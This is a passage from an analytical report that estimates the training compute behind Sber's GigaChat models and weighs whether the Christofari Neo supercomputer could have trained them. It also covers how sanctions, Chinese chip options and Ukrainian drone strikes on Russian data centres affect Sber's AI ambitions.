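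| GigaChat 4, 20 trillion | 460 | 580 | 770 | 1,150 |

For a mixture-of-experts model, 40% of peak is optimistic. DeepSeek's V3, which has a very similar design, has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported that this took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. That works out at 35% of the chips' 16-bit peak, even though DeepSeek used faster FP8 arithmetic, which the A100 lacks.

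Sber's own figures for the smaller GigaChat-A3B suggest even less. The team reported that training it emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the grid emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a typical value for Russia, and cooling and other overheads added 30%, the hardware used about 480,000 kilowatt-hours. An A100 draws up to 400 watts by itself and about 800 with its share of the server's power. If the run used A100s, it took 0.6 to 1.2 million GPU-hours, depending on which of the two the team counted. That would be one to two months on all of Neo, at a utilisation of 15 to 30%.

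At 30% utilisation, Neo would have needed about 15 months to train GigaChat 3 Ultra, but Sber released the model 11 months after DeepSeek published the design of V3 in late December 2024. In that time the developers also had to adapt the design, test it and teach the trained model to follow instructions. It is possible but unlikely that Neo did the training alone, because that would have required either fewer tokens than reported or unusually high utilisation, and shutting out every other user for most of the year.

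The later models would have been even harder to train on Neo. GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 together required about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, which would take Neo more than two years even at 40% of its peak speed. Sber released both within 12 months of the GigaChat 3 preview. Some of the training may have begun before the preview, but Neo would have been in use for GigaChat 3 then.

### Compared with other developers

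By the same rule, DeepSeek V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so Sber's late-2025 flagship used roughly as much computing as the Chinese model it followed, about a year later. The leading American companies were using far more by then. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July of that year. That is around 165 times the estimate for GigaChat 3 Ultra and 100 times the one for GigaChat 4. Such outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the gap is much larger than that.

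### What the estimate leaves out

The figures cover one successful pass through the training text. As with Sber's earlier models, failed runs and experiments used additional computing power. GigaChat 3.5 probably needed many such runs, because its developers paired each feature meant to speed up the model with another to keep training stable.

Generating synthetic text also takes computing power, about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra wrote all 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, that would add 4 × 10^23 operations, or 13% of the main run. Sber may have used smaller models, which would need less computing power.

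After the main training, further stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. For GigaChat-A3B, these stages took little computing power, raising emissions by 1 to 2%, from 251 tonnes for the base model to 253 and 255 tonnes for the two finished versions. The newer models probably used a larger share of their computing power on these stages, because GigaChat 3.5 added online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers during training and learns from their scores.

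Inference, the work of answering users, takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so GigaChat 4 would have to process about 60 trillion tokens before inference used as much computation as its main training run. Sber doesn't publish its traffic. Memory is the more immediate constraint. Faisal reports that in FP8, one copy of GigaChat 4 needs two servers with eight 80-gigabyte H100s each, and in 16-bit numbers it needs four. Neo's servers have the same amount of memory, so the whole machine could hold 24 copies in 16-bit form, with nothing left over for training.

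### Did Sber train GigaChat on Christofari Neo?

No technical source confirms that any version of GigaChat was trained on Christofari Neo. The *GigaChat Family* paper, the GigaChat 3 README and the model cards for 3.1 and 3.5 do not name the training machine. AI-Radar reported that the developers had trained the 3.1 models on their own computing resources, which could mean Neo or any other hardware Sber owns.

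The best evidence linking the Christofari supercomputers to GigaChat concerns its first version. The second training stage of ruGPT-3.5-13B ran on A100s, and Christofari Neo was Sber's known A100 machine at the time. But most of the training ran on V100s, probably those in the original Christofari.

GigaChat-A3B could well have been trained on Christofari Neo. The original Christofari is very unlikely because its V100 GPUs lack hardware support for bfloat16, the format the team used for most of the training. The paper mentions the difficulties of training on more than 256 GPUs, and Neo has about three times as many. But other A100 or H100 clusters would fit this evidence just as well.

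GigaChat 3.5 was almost certainly not trained on Christofari Neo. Its developers used native FP8, an 8-bit number format, at every stage of training, and Neo's A100 chips can store FP8 numbers but cannot calculate with them directly. The release announcement for GigaChat 3.5, as reposted on Telegram, credits custom code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Together these details point to Nvidia chips newer than the A100. GigaChat 3.1 used FP8 only in a late stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, so its number format does not show which hardware was used for the main training run.

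Sber's developers had newer chips by then. Their March 2026 entry on the Russian benchmark site MERA, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), lists 32 H100s as the test hardware. (Another of their MERA entries lists a single A100, which is far too small to run the model and was probably just in the computer that sent it the questions.) The H100s were for running the model, and 32 of them could not have trained it in any reasonable time. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, a little over three times the speed of an A100. Sber would have needed about 1,300 H100s to train GigaChat 4 in five months at 30% utilisation, or possibly fewer with FP8.

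## Sanctions and the search for more computing power, 2022 to 2026

When Sber built Christofari Neo in 2021, it could buy Nvidia's chips openly. Three months after Sber presented the machine, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States cut the bank off from its main hardware supplier.

### What changed in 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, the US Treasury ordered American banks to close the accounts Sberbank used for dollar payments. On 6 April it froze the bank's American assets and barred Americans from doing business with it. The Commerce Department meanwhile began to require a licence for exports of advanced chips and computers to Russia and refused most applications. The rule also covers resale, so a dealer in a third country needs a licence to send Nvidia's data-centre chips to Russia.

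Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and announced in October that it would close its business there. It began shipping the H100 at about the same time, so the 32 H100s that Sber's developers listed in 2026 either came through intermediaries or stood in a data centre abroad. *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, says that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed for training. The H100 evidence fits better with the account the IT expert Mikhail Klimarev gave in another Reuters report, *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, published by KSL. He said that equipment still arrives, but by indirect routes and at a high price, and that buyers must first find someone willing to risk sanctions.

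The sanctions also affected SberCloud, the company that rented out the two supercomputers. US blocking sanctions automatically cover any company in which a blocked owner holds at least half. According to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds*, Sber fully controlled SberCloud until May 2022, when it gave up its stake. The company then renamed itself Cloud.ru, and a large group of technical specialists from Intel's Russian office joined it that year.

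It is less clear which of the two companies kept the supercomputers. In October 2026 Reuters described both as Sberbank's and said they were functioning, with Neo in Moscow, but this doesn't prove ownership. The bank may own the hardware while Cloud.ru operates some of it for customers.

### Where the money went

Sber's spending on AI has risen steeply under sanctions. In Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025), Gref put it at just over 100 billion roubles in 2024 and 150 billion in 2025, with 350 billion (about $4.2 billion at the exchange rate of autumn 2026) planned for 2026. The year is not over, so there is no full-year figure yet.

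Gref said that practically all of the money would go into generative AI, but he did not say how much would be spent on hardware. Training runs alone cannot account for much of the total. About 1,300 H100s could train GigaChat 4 in five months, using about 4.7 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, a plausible rental price outside Russia, that comes to $14 million, or a third of one per cent of the 2026 budget. Even if Sber paid five times as much, the run would use less than 2% of the budget. The rest has to cover experiments, staff, the cost of serving users, and any chips and buildings Sber buys.

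The largest known building project is a data centre in Balakovo, a city on the Volga. Sberbank signed a memorandum on it with the regional government and the electricity company Rosseti in December 2020. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) gives a planned size of 120,000 servers on 60,000 square metres and a completion date in early 2027. In 2024 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the site would host Russia's biggest supercomputer, starting in 2027.

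h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026), a weaker source, puts the cost at 122.2 billion roubles and full completion in 2030, with part of the site already in use. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction. If the cost includes equipment, it works out at about a million roubles, or $12,000, per server. A server with eight modern GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nearly all of the 120,000 would have to be ordinary servers for banking and government services. The headline number therefore gives no idea of how much AI computing power Sber plans to install there.

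Cloud.ru's acting chief executive, Mikhail Lobotsky, announced plans for a data centre near Moscow that would cost about 30 billion roubles and might have more power than the 56.1 megawatts the company now leases. Lobotsky said that one rack of modern servers draws 150 kilowatts on average, as much as 15 of Christofari's servers. Cloud.ru was still negotiating with contractors and had set no construction schedule. The project would be large for the company, whose revenue in 2025 was 76.5 billion roubles. Sber no longer owns Cloud.ru, so it would have to rent any of the new capacity it used, like any other customer.

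In January 2026 Sber also bought 41.9% of Element, a Russian microelectronics manufacturer, for 27 billion roubles. The purchase does not help GigaChat for now. According to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"*, Element makes products for defence and industry, not AI accelerators, and Russian chips do not yet offer competitive performance.

### Chinese chips

That leaves China as the main alternative to Nvidia. During President Vladimir Putin's visit there in May 2026, Gref told Russian state television that Sber hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not specify which ones, Bryanski (2026) reported in *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*. The most likely candidate is Huawei's newest AI accelerator, the Ascend 950. A person familiar with Gref's discussions in China told Reuters that they were inconclusive, and Sber was still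 negotiating with Chinese chipmakers in October.

Sber has to compete for these chips with Chinese internet companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, ordered $5.6 billion worth early in 2026, more than Sber's AI budget for the year. Huawei planned to make 750,000 processors in 2026, but www1.ru reported that its yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, was still low.

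Yet Sber would need only a small part of that output to train a model. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at one petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, about 1,300 of them could perform the estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations for GigaChat 4 in five months. At 15%, it would take about 2,500, or a third of one per cent of Huawei's planned production. If Sber cannot get that many, it is because other buyers come first, not because Huawei makes too few. Sber would need many more to run experiments and serve its customers at the same time.

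The chips are also weaker. Bryanski notes that the Ascend 950 trails Nvidia's H200, and the H200's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as high. A buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but this uses more electricity and increases traffic between chips. That traffic lowers utilisation, so doubling the number of chips usually produces less than double the work.

Nvidia's software may be harder to replace than the speed of its chips. In June, Sber's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that Nvidia's hold over AI software through CUDA was an even greater problem than buying chips.

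Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the calculation into steps and calls a ready-made routine for each. For Nvidia chips, these routines come from CUDA libraries refined over almost two decades. Huawei offers its own system, CANN, and an adapter that connects it to PyTorch, so standard steps can run with few changes, but code written specifically for CUDA needs more extensive changes. GigaChat 3.5 contains such code, and a ready-made replacement is less likely because the model's linear attention layers are less common than ordinary attention.

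To train on Huawei chips, Sber's engineers would have to rewrite those routines and switch to Huawei's software for exchanging data between chips. They would then have to check that a test model learns as well as it does on Nvidia hardware. Small differences in rounding can destabilise a long training run, and finding the cause may take weeks.

Running a finished model is easier than training one, because the calculations are simpler and an error spoils one answer instead of a whole training run. Memory would also be less of a problem, because Huawei has announced versions of the Ascend 950 with at least 112 gigabytes each. Eight of them could hold GigaChat 4 in 8-bit form, which would take 16 H100s. Sber could move its users' requests to Chinese chips first and keep its Nvidia chips for training. Gref's remark about using Chinese chips "for GigaChat" fits this plan as well as it fits a complete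 switch.

Sber may have started already, since www1.ru describes its infrastructure as a mix of Western and Chinese chips, without naming models or quantities. Cloud.ru was testing Russian and Chinese servers for its new site in 2026 and considered them the most likely choice. The www1.ru report of Lobotsky's announcement included no test results. A published speed for GigaChat on an Ascend chip would show how much of Vedyakhin's software problem remains.

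### Drones, electricity and Kazakhstan

In October 2026 Russian companies also risked losing the hardware they already had. Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's data centres in Sasovo and Vladimir, which housed its three supercomputers. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reported that drones also damaged a third site, in the Kaluga region, on 9 October, between those two strikes. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, called the attacks a new phase in Ukraine's air campaign. Kyiv described them as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets in Ukraine.

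Drones attacked Sber's Balakovo site on the night of 14 October. Photographs suggest damage to the data centre building and to a hangar about 200 metres away. The Ukrainian arms manufacturer Fire Point claimed responsibility for the strike. Vedyakhin confirmed the attack and said that all the bank's systems were working normally, but BFM.ru's *«Сбер» подтвердил атаку БПЛА на свой дата-центр* (2026) said users were reporting faults in some online services, including Sber's. Four days later drones hit the internet company VK's site near St Petersburg, the fifth Russian data centre attacked in less than two weeks, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026).

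The Balakovo strike probably did not affect the Christofari machines, which are in Moscow, hundreds of kilometres away. It could still delay the new supercomputer planned for 2027. Sber did not say whether any AI hardware was already on the site. The military blogger Alexander Kots credited Sber with protecting its property better than Yandex, citing the bank's lack of disruption and the breakdowns at Yandex. But Balakovo was unfinished, while Yandex's sites were running live services, so the difference in disruption is weak evidence of how well either company defended its sites.

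After drones targeted Russian data centres, Putin signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, came to Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November and told Putin that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. Reuters cited a report in the newspaper Kommersant that Gref regularly discussed AI with Tokayev. Neither Sber nor Yandex has said publicly whether it will move services abroad.

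Kazakh companies can buy the chips that Russian companies cannot. In October the financial group Freedom Holding announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, costing hundreds of millions of dollars. If each server has eight chips, as in Nvidia's standard design, the cluster would have up to 2,400 chips and a theoretical speed about 22 times that of Neo. At 30% utilisation it could train a model like GigaChat 4 in about five weeks. Sber's 2026 AI budget could cover the purchase price.

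Freedom itself is unlikely to rent chips to Sber. Freedom's shares trade on Nasdaq in New York, and its founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business links with Russia. Any other Kazakh owner of Nvidia chips would also risk US sanctions, and probably the loss of future deliveries, by renting them to a blocked bank.

At the same conference, Putin said that shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components "are becoming bottlenecks in the technological race". At Sber's present scale, chips limit training more than electricity does. About 1,300 H100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw roughly 2 megawatts, and Cloud.ru alone leases more than 25 times that much power. Electricity becomes a serious constraint for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but Russia would have to obtain those chips first.

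### Is a lack of chips the reason for the lag?

At Sber's GigaConf conference on 23 September 2026, Gref estimated that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and feared that the gap would persist. According to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026), he said that success now goes to whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing power. Six days later he called the difficulty of buying modern GPUs the biggest reason for Russia's lag behind the United States and China.

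The argument about experiments is sound. If a team wanted to test 500 designs and each test occupied 64 GPUs for a week, Neo could run 12 tests at once and would need about 42 weeks. A cluster of 8,000 similar GPUs could run 125 at once and finish in four weeks. That number of tests is realistic because the developers of Kandinsky 3.0 ran about 500 experiments, though many of theirs were probably smaller. A team that waits longer for results also starts its next round of experiments later, so the delays add up.

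DeepSeek's history partly supports Gref. Its V3 took about as many operations to train as GigaChat 3 Ultra, which has a similar design and came out 11 months later, so the size of the final run cannot explain why DeepSeek released its model first. But DeepSeek could use a cluster of about 10,000 A100s built by its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Neo has less than a twelfth as many, so DeepSeek's researchers could run far more experiments.

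The same comparison weakens the argument that sanctions caused Sber's disadvantage, because part of it predates the export controls. High-Flyer began building its cluster in 2021, when Sber could still buy A100s freely and chose to install about 800. Sber's technology chief said at the time that capital was not a constraint. Sber's misjudgement was a common one, since few companies foresaw how much computing power language models would soon need. The export controls then made it much harder for Sber to catch up.

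Sanctions did not stop Sber from building larger models. The estimated computing power behind its flagship model rose by about 60% between GigaChat 3 Ultra and GigaChat 4, in a year when the bank planned to more than double its AI spending. The sanctions seem to have made chips scarcer and more expensive without cutting off the supply completely.

Gref also overstated the contrast with China. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reported his view that Chinese companies are not limited in capacity. Their capacity is limited, since they compete for Huawei's output and US export controls restrict their access to Nvidia's best chips too, but they have more chips than Sber and a domestic supplier.

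The six-month figure is uncertain. Gref attributed it to "all estimates" without naming a test, and Reuters cites Sber's estimate that it is up to nine months behind the leaders in the United States and China. Both figures come from Sber itself. The gap was wider in 2025 if measured by the 11 months between DeepSeek V3 and GigaChat 3 Ultra, although Sber may have narrowed it since.

Gref also has an interest in blaming the hardware, because a shortage caused by foreign governments reflects less badly on Sber's management than slow research or poor planning, and it strengthens the case for state help in getting chips. Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed with Gref that developing Russian AI is very difficult in current conditions, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Yandex competes with Sber and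 has no reason to excuse it, but shares its interest in blaming the hardware.

Maxim Oreshkin, the deputy head of Putin's administration, replied to Gref at GigaConf that adding parameters and improving models eventually runs into limits, and that how people use a model and fit it into real work matters far more. This disputes how much the lag matters but is compatible with Gref's explanation of it. The argument also suits Oreshkin politically, since his government cannot supply the chips. Still, Gref's own statements give it some support. In November 2025 he said that Sber's investments in generative AI were not yet paying off, while he expected AI as a whole to bring the bank 1.4 trillion roubles over 2024 and 2025.
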